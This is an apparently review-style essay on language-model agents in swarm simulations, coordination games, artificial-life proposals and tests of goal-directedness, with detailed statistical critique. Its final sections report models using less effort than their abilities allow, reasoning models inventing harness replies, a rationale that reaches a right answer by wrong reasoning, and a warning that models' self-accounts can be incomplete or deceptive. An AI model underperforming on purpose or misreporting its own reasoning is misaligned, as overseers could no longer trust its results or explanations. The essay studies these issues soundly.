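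### Ten ants, a thousand steps, five runs

With the final prompt, Jimenez-Romero and colleagues ran each kind of colony five times, with 10 ants and 1,000 steps per run. Prompted and coded colonies both gathered about 85 units of food, with standard deviations of about 7 and 20 respectively. Mixed colonies, with five ants of each kind, gathered about 95, with a standard deviation of about 12.

The coded ants were a little faster at getting home, taking 21 steps on average from the nearest food against 23 for the prompted ants. They usually found food sooner as well. The median search for the farthest patch took 47 steps in coded colonies and 105 in prompted ones. But a few coded ants got badly lost, one of them for 720 steps, whereas the longest search by a prompted ant took 342. This may explain why the coded colonies' totals varied more, if they really did. A standard comparison of the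 two variances, with five runs each, gives a p-value of about 0.07. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference.)

More strikingly, Jimenez-Romero and colleagues claim that mixing the two kinds of ant gives better results than using either alone. They suggest that fixed rules handle the routine parts of foraging while the model deals with uncertain situations. They report p-values close to zero for comparisons between the mixed colonies and each of the others, but an effect size of only about 0.2. The effect size, Cohen's d, is the gap between two averages divided by the typical standard deviation. For the mixed and prompted colonies, the totals give a gap of 10 and a typical standard deviation of 9.8, so d should be about 1.

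The most likely explanation is that the team fed the statistical tests the running total at every step instead of one final total per run. A total that climbs steadily from 0 to 85 has an average of 42.5 over the run and a standard deviation of about 25. One that climbs to 95 has an average of 47.5 and a standard deviation of about 27. The averages differ by 5, and dividing that by 26, the midpoint of the two standard deviations, gives 0.19, which is very close to the published figure. In that case, the tests treated five runs as 5,000 data points, even though each running total is almost the same as the one before. With that many data points, even a small gap would look highly significant.

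Using the five final totals, the test statistic for mixed against prompted colonies is

t = 10 / √(12²/5 + 7²/5) ≈ 1.6,

which gives a p-value of about 0.15. Against the coded colonies, it is about 0.37. The 95% confidence interval for the advantage over prompted colonies runs from about −5 to +25 units. Five runs do not support the claim that mixing helps, though they don't refute it either. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 units, the team would need about 17 runs of each kind for the comparison with prompted colonies and about 44 for the one with coded colonies.

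The journal version's conclusion is more cautious and calls the advantage "a promising trend". It recommends longer simulations, but additional runs would be more useful, because the food runs out after about 2,000 steps and every colony then has the same total. A *Correction* from Jimenez-Romero, Yegenoglu and Blum (2026) adds missing citations to the original NetLogo models but does not change the statistics.

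### Birds that give reasons

The same team also wrote a prompt for the birds in NetLogo's flocking model, a version of the classic Boids simulation. Each bird in Boids adjusts its heading by three principles: separation (keeping its distance from neighbours), alignment (matching their direction) and cohesion (moving towards them). The ants' final prompt spelled out rules, but the birds' prompt gave only the names of these principles and the largest turn allowed for each. It relied on what GPT-4o had already learned about flocking.

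Here too the first prompt failed, partly because the model added explanations that the harness could not read. The team then told it to return only a short structured record containing the new heading. Small flocks formed, but many headings were opposite to those the coded rule gave. NetLogo measures headings like a compass, with 0° for north and 90° for east, and the prompt had not mentioned this. Mathematicians usually measure angles anticlockwise from the horizontal axis, so a model could easily use the wrong convention. Stating the convention in the prompt helped, though some models may not need it. *Controlling Collectives of AI Agents in Reasoning Space with Spatial Transformers* (2026), which describes robots that follow instructions such as "head East", left the convention out of its prompt because probing showed that its language model already assumed compass headings.

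Some birds still flew off in seemingly random directions. GPT-4o gave correct headings when the team asked it to explain its calculations, but its headings were often wrong when it gave only the number. The fourth prompt therefore added a "rationale" field for the model to fill in before the heading, and flocking improved considerably.

This is because a model can use the earlier parts of its reply when it writes the later ones. If the reply has to start with the heading, the model must get from the neighbours' positions to a final angle without writing anything down. Writing the rationale first lets it work out the average heading and the size of each turn in the text before it gives the final number. The fifth and last prompt added an instruction to turn by the shorter route, because birds that needed a small anticlockwise turn had sometimes turned clockwise.

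The final test had 30 birds and 800 steps, again with five runs. Five birds were prompted and 25 used the coded rules. The prompted birds joined the flocks but tended to stay at the edges. They averaged 6.3 neighbours flying in a similar direction, compared with 9.2 for the coded birds around them and 11.4 for birds in all-coded flocks. They also collided less. The 25 coded birds would probably have flocked anyway, so the experiment shows that birds controlled by GPT-4o can join a flock, but not that they can form one.

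Jimenez-Romero and colleagues call the prompted birds "conservative" and wonder whether the model represents distance in an unusual way. The released bird code, *Flocking GPT* (Jimenez-Romero, 2025), suggests a simpler possibility, that the coded and prompted birds follow different separation rules. A coded bird that gets too close to another turns away from that bird's heading, regardless of which side the other bird is on. GPT-4o may have steered away from the neighbour's position instead, which is what separation means in ordinary descriptions of flocking. That would reduce collisions and keep the prompted birds further apart, but nobody has checked this explanation against the logged rationales.

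### A right answer from a wrong calculation

In the one sample calculation the paper prints, a bird is flying at 138°, roughly south-east. It sees one neighbour, 0.53 units to the east and 3.69 to the south, flying at 248°. The model returns a new heading of 146°.

For alignment, the bird should turn towards the neighbour's heading. That is 248 − 138 = 110° clockwise, far more than the permitted turn, so the bird makes the largest alignment turn allowed. For cohesion, it should turn towards the place where the neighbour is. On a compass, the direction of a point 0.53 east and 3.69 south is

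180° − arctan(0.53/3.69) ≈ 172°.

This is 34° clockwise, again more than the limit, so the bird makes the largest cohesion turn allowed. The neighbour is too far away for separation to matter. The two turns add up to 8°, and 138 + 8 = 146, which is the same answer the coded rule gives.

The model's rationale, however, also uses 248° for cohesion, as if the neighbour's heading were the direction towards it. The mistake makes no difference here because 172° and 248° are both clockwise from 138° by more than the limit. It would matter if the neighbour still flew at 248° but were due east of the bird, at 90°. Alignment would then require a clockwise turn and cohesion an anticlockwise one, so the two would partly cancel, but the mistaken method would treat both as clockwise and still return 146°.

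This example shows that comparing final headings with those of the coded rule, as the team did while revising the prompt, can miss an error in the method. One example can't show how often GPT-4o made that mistake. It also shows that a written rationale can make answers more accurate overall even when the rationale itself is wrong.

### Three birds and 1,350 prompts

*LLM-Powered Swarms* (Rahman, Schranz and Hayat, 2025) compared a coded version of Boids with a prompted one in which a GPT model ran every bird. Each bird needed three calls per step, one for each principle, so 30 trials with 3 birds and 5 steps took 1,350 prompts. The coded simulation took 3.53 seconds in total and the prompted one 1,054, about 300 times as long. (The paper's times per trial, 0.06 and 34.98 seconds, would make the ratio nearer 580.) In a simulation that waits for every reply, slowness only makes the run longer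 and more expensive, but in a physical system it can also affect stability.

The coded birds scored better on cohesion and separation, and the prompted birds varied more between trials. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to vague wording such as "move slightly". Another possible cause is that their prompts end with an instruction to output only the vector, with no additional text. GPT-4o made errors under the same condition in the earlier bird experiment. Asking for a rationale would have been an easy way to check this. The simulation had only three birds and ran for five steps, so the quality scores deserve less weight than the timings.

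The team's ant experiment gave the opposite result. It used ant colony optimisation, a method for finding short routes, on the simplest possible problem, a choice between a short path and a long path connecting the same two points. In the coded version, an ant chooses at random, with odds that favour short paths and paths with more pheromone. The ant adds pheromone to the path it takes, and some pheromone evaporates each round. Over 18 rounds, the coded ants took the short path 61% of the time in the early phase, 72% in the middle and 73% in the late phase. The prompted ants took it 52%, 87% and 100% of the time in the same three phases.

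The first version of the prompt, which gave the lengths and pheromone levels of the two paths, did much worse, and the model did not explore at all. The final prompt also includes the round number, the current phase and instructions for that phase. In the early phase the instructions are to explore, "aiming for roughly 50/50", and in the late phase they are to exploit the better path. The figures of 52% and 100% are close to these instructions. One of the four performance measures, learning efficiency, scores how closely a run follows this progression from exploring to exploiting, so it partly measures how well the model follows the prompt.

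The coded ants had no such schedule. A few extra lines of code could have given them one and made the comparison fairer. They also catch up with more time, reaching about 98% by round 200. All 30 coded trials of 500 rounds took about 10 seconds, whereas the 18 prompted rounds took 27 minutes. Rahman and colleagues credit their prompt for the result. The experiment shows that people can write a search strategy in English and a model will carry it out. This is useful to know, but it is not evidence that the model searches better than the algorithm.

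### How much did the model contribute?

In the released code for Jimenez-Romero's ants, the model has at most 144 different observations to respond to. Each observation contains one of four values for pheromone (left, front, right or none), three for nest scent, two for being at the nest, two for carrying food and three for the amount of food underfoot (4 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 144). A prompted colony calls the model 10,000 times in a run. Since the model gives nearly the same reply to the same observation, someone could query it once for each of the 144 observations, save the replies in a table and run the ants from the table with almost no change in behaviour.

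The harness also blocks some mistakes, such as picking up food where there is none or dropping it outside the nest. The final prompt contains most of the coded ants' rules in English because the team kept revising it until the prompted ants behaved like the coded ones. Both kinds of colony gathered about 85 units of food. Given those revisions, this result is better evidence of how well English can express the rules than of what GPT-4o itself knows about foraging. The comparison between English and code is also slightly flawed, since the released harness lets prompted ants smell the nest from two squares away and coded ants from only one.

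The model still had to turn one paragraph into sensible actions for all those cases, many of which the paragraph does not mention. In early tests, other models often dropped food at random and failed to organise. GPT-4o's feedback on ambiguous wording also guided some of the revisions, so the model's contribution is not entirely separate from the experimenters'.

We can't tell from the experiment whether stating a goal made any difference. The final prompt includes the task of bringing food to the nest as well as the rules for doing it, and the rules might be enough by themselves. Removing or changing the sentence about the task while keeping the rules would have been an easy way to test this.

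A more recent system leaves the movements to code and gives the model only the larger choices. In *LLM-Foraging*, Li, Gutierrez and colleagues (2026) simulated wheeled robots that use an established algorithm, inspired by seed-harvesting ants, to collect items and bring them to a central zone. When a robot has delivered an item, come back with nothing, or searched for 60 seconds without success, GPT-5-mini picks the robot's next step from a short list of ready-made actions, such as returning to the last place where the robot found something. If the model's reply is late or invalid, the robot follows the original algorithm instead. This happened in only 3 of 53,189 calls, which took 6.6 seconds each on average.

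The prompted robots collected more items than the coded ones in 33 of 36 combinations of team size, arena and layout, by an average of 70%. The advantage was largest, at 142%, when the items were clustered. The researchers had tuned the coded robots for only one of the 36 combinations, and estimate that tuning them for all 36 would take 21,600 hours of simulation. Limited tuning doesn't fully explain the advantage, because the prompted robots also won in the combination the coded robots were tuned for. The prompted robots' three losses were all in the largest arena with randomly scattered items.

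But the new design changes the robots' options and timing as well as how decisions are made. A prompted robot that comes back empty-handed may return to its last successful spot, which the original algorithm does not allow at that point, and it reconsiders its search on a timer instead of at random. Li, Gutierrez and colleagues do not report a version in which a simple fixed rule or random choice picks from the same list of actions. Without that comparison, some of the 70% could come from the longer list and the timer, which the experimenters wrote.

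## Can prompts turn separate agents into a coordinated group?

The prompted ants could influence one another through the pheromone and food on their shared map. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) gave groups of agents much less information in a guessing game. Each agent names a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents never see each other's numbers and do not know how many players there are. After every round, they all get the same message, "too high" or "too low". Groups of people reliably solve this game by settling into different roles. Riedl tested whether language models do the same, and whether the prompt makes a difference.

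### Why ten identical agents get stuck

Suppose the target is 87 and ten agents all use binary search, which means guessing the midpoint of the numbers that are still possible (rounded down here). Each guesses 25, for a total of 250, and the message is "too high". They then guess 12, 5, 8, 10 and 9, for totals of 120, 50, 80, 100 and 90. Ten equal guesses always add up to a multiple of ten, so the total can move between 80 and 90 but never reach 87. To reach it, seven agents must guess 9 while three stay at 8, and nothing in the message helps an agent choose between them. Riedl ran the game with simple programs that follow binary search exactly, and they won only when the target was divisible by the number of agents.

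Luck can also break the deadlock, so a win is poor evidence that the agents coordinated. If each agent chose between 8 and 9 by tossing a coin, exactly seven would choose 9 in about 12% of rounds, and the group would win after eight or nine rounds on average. In Riedl's preliminary runs with 7,150 groups of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds of winning by about 50%, which fits this explanation. Each additional member reduced the odds by about 8%.

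Dividing the task among ten agents also makes it harder. A single agent that controlled the whole total could find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses. Riedl claims only that agents that have to play as a group may come to complement each other, not that groups beat a single agent.

### Measuring what only the group predicts

Riedl looks for synergy, which is information that several sources provide together but none provides alone. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, seeing one leaves the odds that they match at 50:50, but seeing both shows whether they match. The two coins therefore carry one bit of synergy about whether they match. A bit is the information gained from answering a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Two thermometers in the same room carry mostly redundant information, because either one gives the room's temperature. Information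 that only one source has is called unique.

One of Riedl's measures compares the group with its members:

score = I(V now; V next) − Σ I(Xₖ now; V next)

Here V is the group's error, the total minus the target. Xₖ is how far agent k's guess is from an equal share of the target, and the sum runs over all agents. I stands for mutual information, the number of bits of information one quantity gives about another. The main analysis sorts every quantity into "high" or "low", so no single term can exceed one bit. A positive score means the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the sum of what each Xₖ gives separately.

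The score is easy to misread in both directions. A negative score does not rule out synergy, because the score subtracts shared information up to ten times. For example, if ten identical agents alternate perfectly between too high and too low, the group's error gives one bit of information about the next error, but so does each agent, and the score is 1 − 10 = −9.

A positive score does not prove that the agents interact, either. Suppose ten agents ignore all the messages, and each independently tends to stay near its own last guess, with a correlation of 0.9 from one round to the next. The group's current error then predicts its next error fairly well, but each agent makes up only a tenth of the total and predicts the group's next error badly. For bell-shaped variation, the score is about 0.406 − 10 × 0.0245 ≈ 0.16 bits.

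This is why Riedl compares the real scores with scores from shuffled data. One test shuffles the guesses among the agents within each round. The ten numbers and their total stay the same, but an agent that always guessed low no longer does. If the real score differs clearly from the shuffled ones, it matters which agent made which guess. The score for the ten stubborn agents in the example would not differ clearly, because those agents are interchangeable.

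The other test shuffles the agents' guesses in time to see whether they depend on one another from round to round. The main text describes shifting each agent's sequence, which keeps its own pattern but changes its timing relative to the others. The appendix instead describes cutting the run into short blocks and reordering them for all agents together. This version might wrongly identify the stubborn agents as coordinated, because reordering the blocks also breaks up their individual habits. Riedl reduces this risk by first removing steady trends from each agent's guesses, or by subtracting the behaviour of the programmed binary-search agents.

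### Three prompts for the same game

The main experiment used groups of ten GPT-4.1 agents, with 200 groups for each of three prompts. The plain prompt explains the game and recommends binary search. The persona prompt also gives each agent a different character, such as a Serbian quantum-computing engineer in Berlin who likes classical music. The third prompt keeps the personas and asks each agent to think step by step about what others might guess, and to adjust its own guess "to complement the group". One agent with this prompt guessed the midpoint and reasoned that "if my compañeros are clever, they'll flank me with 8 and 10".

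The three kinds of group did not differ significantly in how often they won. Lasting differences between agents, such as one agent consistently guessing lower than the rest, were more common with personas and most common with the third prompt. The third prompt was also the only one with which the guesses of three agents, taken together, predicted the group's next error better than the shuffled data did (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁴).

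The evidence for synergy itself is less consistent. When Riedl pools the groups, all three conditions have positive whole-group scores. But only about 3.5% of individual groups had scores that were significant at the 5% level, fewer than chance alone should produce. The pooled result must come from many groups with slightly positive scores or a few with extreme ones, so it is hard to say that any particular group coordinated.

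A second measure estimates synergy in pairs of agents from how much their current guesses jointly reveal about both of their next guesses. Synergy was significant in 37% of plain groups, 44% of persona groups and only 18% of groups with the third prompt. Three agents also predicted the group's error no better than the best two of them. Riedl describes the groups with the third prompt as "robust but informationally redundant", which seems right. Play clearly became more orderly when agents were asked to think about each other, but much of that order looks like alignment with a common signal.

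Some of the results depend on the baseline. When Riedl sorted guesses into three categories instead of two and removed steady trends, pairs showed synergy with the first two prompts but not with the third (p = 0.99). When Riedl subtracted the binary-search programs' behaviour instead, pairs showed synergy only with the third prompt (p = 0.025). In the first ten rounds alone, the whole-group score was also positive only for the third prompt (p = 0.028). Riedl considers the binary-search baseline stricter and more relevant, which is reasonable, but p-values of this size are weak evidence when there are so many versions of the analysis.

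The link to winning is also tentative. Neither synergy nor redundancy alone predicted success, but their combination did (p = 0.014). Riedl suggests that a group needs redundancy to stay aimed at the same target and synergy to divide the work.

The comparison also doesn't show which part of the third prompt mattered. No group received the instruction to think about others without also receiving personas. Only the third prompt asks for step-by-step thinking, which may matter because GPT-4o's birds flocked much better once they had to write a rationale. The instruction to complement the group also comes close to stating the solution. Neither particular characters nor more diverse casts affected the results, so the personas may work only because they make ten identical prompts different. If so, ten arbitrary labels might work as well.

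### The same game with other models

Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models, using 100 groups per prompt. The table shows how often they won.

| Model | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Personas probably helped Gemini and Qwen3, since with 100 groups in each cell the gaps have p-values of roughly 0.02 and 0.004, respectively. Adding the instruction to think about others gave no further benefit, as success fell in three of the four models and rose by two points in the other.

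Llama 8B mostly swung between too high and too low until the game ended. Yet 86% of its plain groups had statistically detectable differences between agents, a higher share than for Llama 70B or Gemini. Agents can evidently differ in ways that don't help the group.

Qwen3 failed in another way. Its agents noticed that 8 was too low and 9 too high, but kept rereading the instructions without settling on a guess. Some considered the correct explanation, that the other players might have changed their numbers, but still could not decide what to do. Riedl stopped these loops by adding a line telling an agent to repeat its last guess if it had re-evaluated it more than once. The line may also have helped the agents play the game, because a group stuck between 80 and 90 needs some agents to keep their guesses while others change theirs. Qwen3's success rates are therefore not strictly comparable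 with those of the other models.

### When should anyone call a group emergent?

Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, want other researchers to adopt this kind of test. They complain that people call almost any impressive group "emergent" or "more than the sum of its parts", and that nobody can settle such claims without a common criterion. They propose that a system's behaviour counts as emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. For two sources, information decomposition splits the total into four parts:

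total = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

Measurements of A, B and the pair provide three equations for these four unknowns, so a researcher has to define one of the parts before calculating the others, and the results depend on that definition. For example, suppose a lamp lights only when two switches are both on, and each switch is on half the time. A common definition sets the redundant part equal to the information that the less informative switch provides about the lamp, which gives 0.5 bits of synergy. Another definition, which Riedl and Rosas work through in their appendix, gives 0.31 bits. They acknowledge that no definition is best for every purpose and recommend checking a result with at least two. The full decomposition also becomes unmanageable with six or more sources, so Riedl analysed ten agents mostly in groups of two or three.

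Riedl and Rosas anticipate the objection that simpler statistics would be enough. They reply that researchers can keep using these, but that a single figure for how strongly agents are connected cannot distinguish ten agents doing the same thing from ten doing complementary things. The guessing game supports this. However, they also cite the game as showing that thinking about others shifts groups "toward synergy dominance", which is hard to reconcile with the 18% of groups in which pairs showed significant synergy. With a shared vocabulary, readers can spot this kind of mismatch, but it can still occur.

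Their criterion would be useful for claims such as those in *LLM Collectives Self-Organize to Solve Problems Following Hallmarks of Biological Collective Intelligence*, which describes a model that solved a mathematical problem by simulating a conference of experts. The experts divided up the work without being told to, and the discussion moved from scattered checking to a predictable consensus. But one model wrote every expert's part, and it may have been reproducing how such conversations usually go. The comparison with cells or insects also assumes separate units that have to get information about each other.

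Synergy also doesn't measure whether a group has a goal. Two coins have as much synergy as any two sources can have about a yes-or-no question, but coins have no goals. In the guessing game, every agent's prompt includes the goal of matching the target, and synergy describes only how the agents' guesses combine.

### What newer models do

Most of the models in Riedl's experiments are now old, but newer ones still have trouble coordinating without communicating. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested models on nine simple games. In one, Alice sees a cat or a dog and Bob has to guess which. Alice can signal by switching a light on or off, which loses no points, or give up 5 points to remove a wall so that Bob sees the animal. They gain 10 points for a correct guess and lose 10 for a wrong one. They have never agreed on what the light means, so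 they score 0 on average if Bob guesses from it, while removing the wall guarantees them 5.

Many models used the light anyway and described their own code as the natural one. Gemini 3 Pro took "on" to mean cat, while GPT-5.2 took it to mean dog. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy made the results worse. GPT-5.2 as Alice then removed the wall about 5% of the time, down from about 75%, and otherwise turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. Among more recent models, more reasoning made Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the wall more often, but GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2.

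A short set of shared principles worked better. Its main point was to avoid any signal that could just as well mean the opposite. With these principles in the prompt, failures became rarer in six of the nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five for GPT-5.2. The principles also made agents too cautious in games where they could have developed a code through repeated play. A prompt can improve coordination, but a specific rule seems to help more reliably than a general request to consider the other player.

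Agents can also coordinate when nobody has asked them to. In *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026) gave two agents tasks that each required a number only the other could calculate. Two more agents had unrelated tasks. All four could save notes in a shared store, which was described in each prompt as part of the agent's own workspace, and no prompt mentioned other agents. With GPT-6 Astra, agents read each other's notes in all 50 runs. When the researchers removed the words "check your workspace again before submitting", the figure fell to 1 of 50. A second researcher rebuilt the system from a written description and got the same two figures.

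The reminder mattered because every GPT-6 Astra agent looked at the store at the start, when it was empty, and then saved its own result. Without the reminder, it did not look again after its partner had written something. Other models differed widely even with the reminder. Claude Sonnet 5 agents read each other's notes in 2 of 50 runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro agents in none, mainly because agents often wrote nothing down. Biologists call coordination through traces in a shared environment stigmergy, and ants' pheromone trails are the usual example. Abrahamsson and colleagues note that reading another agent's note does not show that anyone meant to communicate.

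### Borrowing from embryos and from evolution

If small changes in wording matter this much, a designer might do better to copy how living things organise themselves. *Morphogenetic Harness* (Xiao and Chang, 2026) tested two biological ideas. The first was cell differentiation, in which cells with the same genes take on different jobs. The harness sorted questions by type and gave the model a "cognitive skill", a prompt written for that type of task. The second was evolution, using colonies of agents that reproduced according to their success and inhibited their neighbours.

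Xiao and Chang tested small models (Claude Haiku, GLM-4-Flash and Grok-3-Mini) on standard tests of school mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Matching skills to tasks raised mathematics scores by 11 to 13 percentage points compared with no special prompt. But the advantage over a generic instruction to reason step by step was not significant overall, so a good match may do little more than encourage the model to reason. Deliberately giving the model the wrong skill lowered mathematics scores by 40 points, which mainly shows that a bad match does harm.

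In these colonies, simulated evolution added nothing beyond the benefit of running several agents, which can be large by itself. If one agent solves a problem half the time, at least one of five independent agents will solve it 1 − 0.5⁵ ≈ 97% of the time, without reproduction or selection. A colony has to beat this rate to show that evolution helped.

Xiao and Chang conclude that designers should borrow biology's blueprint and leave out its processes. For differentiation, the experiment supports only a limited version of this conclusion, because the harness assigned the roles, whereas cells in an embryo take on theirs partly through signals from other cells. For evolution, the trial was narrow. It used one set of colonies on short question-and-answer tests, which give later generations little to build on.

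### Groups of models as artificial life

In *Conversable Complexity* (July 2026), Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues propose a more ambitious use for groups of language-model agents, as a new material for artificial life. This field builds lifelike systems to study which conditions produce them, and its researchers have so far worked with software, robots and chemistry. Each agent would have a lasting memory, a shared pool of tools that all agents could use and extend, and the freedom to act without being asked or to ignore a request. The agents would also share a persistent environment, so later agents could build on what earlier ones left behind.

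They argue that artificial life has always faced a trade-off between how much its units can do and how easy they are to understand. A square in the Game of Life is simple but can do very little, while living cells are capable but hard to understand. A language-model agent is complicated inside, but it communicates with other agents in ordinary language, so a researcher can read how a custom spread through the group, change a single message and rerun the simulation, or ask an agent why it did nothing.

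The paper reviews systems that other people built and contains no new experiments. In one system, six agents that kept their memories in editable files passed on useful procedures as well as unsafe instructions. In another, TerraLingua, agents with limited lifespans left behind objects that later agents used, while an observer model wrote a history of their society. These systems show that such groups can run for a long time and produce plenty to study, but not that the groups are better than older simulations at explaining anything about life.

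Najarro and colleagues also set out five requirements for a good experimental system. It should have a stated target, allow comparison between laboratories, separate real effects from accidents of implementation, let researchers trace group behaviour to individual units, and support the study of life as it could be as well as life as it is. They do not score the systems they review against this list. Separating real effects from accidents of implementation looks especially difficult, because one everyday sentence cut the result for GPT-6 Astra's agents from 50 runs in 50 to 1 in 50. Tracing group behaviour to individual units relies on readable messages, and Najarro and colleagues warn that models' accounts of their own behaviour can be incomplete or deceptive. The bird that reached the right heading by a wrong calculation is a small example.

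Training data raises a deeper difficulty, because it already describes the patterns that artificial life tries to grow from scratch. When simulated birds following three local rules form a flock, we learn that those rules are enough to produce one. When a group of language models develops a custom or a division of labour, the pattern may come from their interaction or from the many descriptions of human groups in their training data. Najarro and colleagues accept that some social behaviour rests on what the models learned in training. Shuffling tests like Riedl's could show whether the agents' behaviours depend on one another, but not whether the pattern would have appeared without those descriptions.

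## How can one measure whether a model pursues the goal it was given?

Jimenez-Romero's ants were first told to find food, but they often moved away from the strongest scent. Nobody could tell from those movements whether GPT-4o was neglecting the goal or was bad at comparing six scent readings. The ants improved when the harness made the comparison for them, so at least part of the problem was ability. Any test of goal-directedness faces this difficulty, since a chess beginner who loses every game may be trying as hard as the opponent. A good measure has to separate what models can do from what they tend to choose, which *Instrumental Choices* (2026) calls "capability" and "propensity".

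### Stacking blocks with a noisy ruler

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how much of its ability a model uses. They compare the model's actual result with the result of acting at random and with the best result that the model's abilities allow:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (attainable − random)

Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 14 centimetres on average, the model's towers average 17, and a builder making full use of the model's abilities could average 18. The score is (17 − 14) / (18 − 14) = 0.75. A model that makes full use of its abilities scores 1, even if imperfect measuring skills keep it below the 19 centimetres a perfect builder might reach. A model that acts at random scores 0, and a score above 1 means that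 the researchers underestimated the model's abilities.

The experiment had four tasks, each with three, four or five blocks.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Measure the blocks and stack the two tallest | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible | Listing the possible divisions, working out heights, picking the best division |
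| Plan and execute | Also build the two towers, move by move | The same, plus building a given pair of towers |
| Combined | Also measure the blocks first | All of the above |

The blocks are between 5 and 10 centimetres high. When the model requests a measurement, the harness returns the true height plus random noise, with a standard deviation of 10% of the height. One reading of a 9-centimetre block is typically off by about 0.9 centimetres, but the average of nine readings is off by about 0.9/√9 = 0.3 centimetres. The model can take any number of measurements. In the building tasks, one action in five turns into a random one, and the harness sometimes adds an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to its reply.

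To estimate the attainable result, the team first gave each model the parts of the task separately. In the height test, for example, the model measured one block and stated its height, and the team recorded the errors. A program then simulated a builder that makes the same errors. Suppose three blocks are really 9.0, 8.6 and 8.2 centimetres high, and the program draws errors of −0.9, +0.1 and +0.2 from the model's record. The blocks seem to be 8.1, 8.7 and 8.4 centimetres high, so the simulated builder stacks the second and third and gets a tower of 16.8 centimetres instead of the possible 17.6. The attainable result is the average over 10,000 such simulations.

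Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most fell short of a full score on some tasks, especially those that involved measuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to a full score, and their shortfall was small enough to be due to chance.

The models usually fell short because they took too few measurements. Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Taking fewer readings can be sensible, because a builder doesn't need the exact height of a block that is clearly short. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured two promising blocks four times each and the other two once, and it built the tallest possible tower. But most models built worse towers than their measuring skills allowed. In another run, Gemini 1.5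 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and then continued without taking any more.

### Is a low score a lack of effort?

The formula counts the whole gap between actual and attainable results as a lack of goal-directedness. But models might also fall short because they get worse as the text they process gets longer. The team tested this by taking the Gemini models through the parts of the task one at a time within a single long conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, so length is not the main explanation.

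Combining several skills may itself be a skill, and this is harder to rule out. A person who can measure and can stack may still lose track when doing both. Everitt and colleagues reply that the logs nearly always show the right general approach, although the models needed a hint that the first arrangement might not be the best on every task except information gathering. The run in which Gemini 1.5 Pro noted what it should do and then didn't do it looks more like a lack of pursuit than of skill, but it is only one run.

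The score can also be too high. If a model takes one reading per block in every situation, including the separate height test, its measured ability will be poor and its attainable result low, so it will score about 1 despite never making an effort. The method assumes that short tasks require less goal-directedness than long ones. The drop in measurements supports this, but it doesn't show that models do their best on the short tasks.

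The team also tried to change the model's effort through the prompt. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" made its towers taller, and telling it "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother" made them shorter, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the towers stayed far below the attainable height, which is somewhat hard to reconcile with the main results, where the same model came close to a full score. Developers may have trained models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with a request for careful measurement. The score covers only the goal in the prompt and can't show which other goals, if any, interfere with it.

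The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. But all four tasks involve blocks, and all eight models are old. The team left out models that reason at length before answering, because these models often made up the harness's replies. Such models are now standard, so we can learn little about current systems from the scores.

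### Tasks that are too easy to fail

Another way to separate ability from tendency is to use tasks so easy that ability hardly matters. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that has to choose the pot with more money, where the pots are red or blue. Any current model can tell that $101 is more than $100, so if a model takes a red pot with $100 over a blue one with $101, the likely cause is a preference for red.

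More ability always helps, but a tendency can be too weak or too strong for a task. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each task a lower and an upper limit, and model the chance of success as

P = A × σ(a(θ − lower)) × σ(a(upper − θ)),

where θ is the strength of the tendency, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), a sets how sharp the limits are, and A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1. The chance is about 50% at either limit. Suppose a prompt makes a model favour red strongly enough to outweigh a difference of $20. It will then fail when the blue pot holds $101 but succeed when it holds $200, because that task has a much higher upper limit.

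The team used prompts to push models from six families towards or away from red, risk, social contact and answering questions beyond their knowledge. Tendencies estimated on one set of tasks predicted behaviour on others, and tendency and ability together predicted it better than either alone. This is good evidence that a prompt can shift what a model does without changing what it can do. However, pursuing a goal usually takes many steps, unlike choosing a pot, which takes one.

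### A key that opens nothing

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested how a model pursues a goal over a longer task. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to reach a goal square on a grid in as few steps as possible. At each step, the harness sent the model the whole map as text, and the model replied with up, down, left or right.

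The team had first tried maps that were partly hidden. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps needlessly and walked into walls. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, avoided the walls but also retraced its steps and entered known dead ends. The team gave up on hidden maps because they couldn't tell whether such failures meant that a model lacked the ability or wasn't pursuing the goal.

With the whole map visible, the share of moves that lay on a shortest route fell from 97% on 7-by-7 grids to 79% on 15-by-15 grids, and from 100% on open grids to 67% in full mazes. We would expect this from a system that pursues the goal with limited skill.

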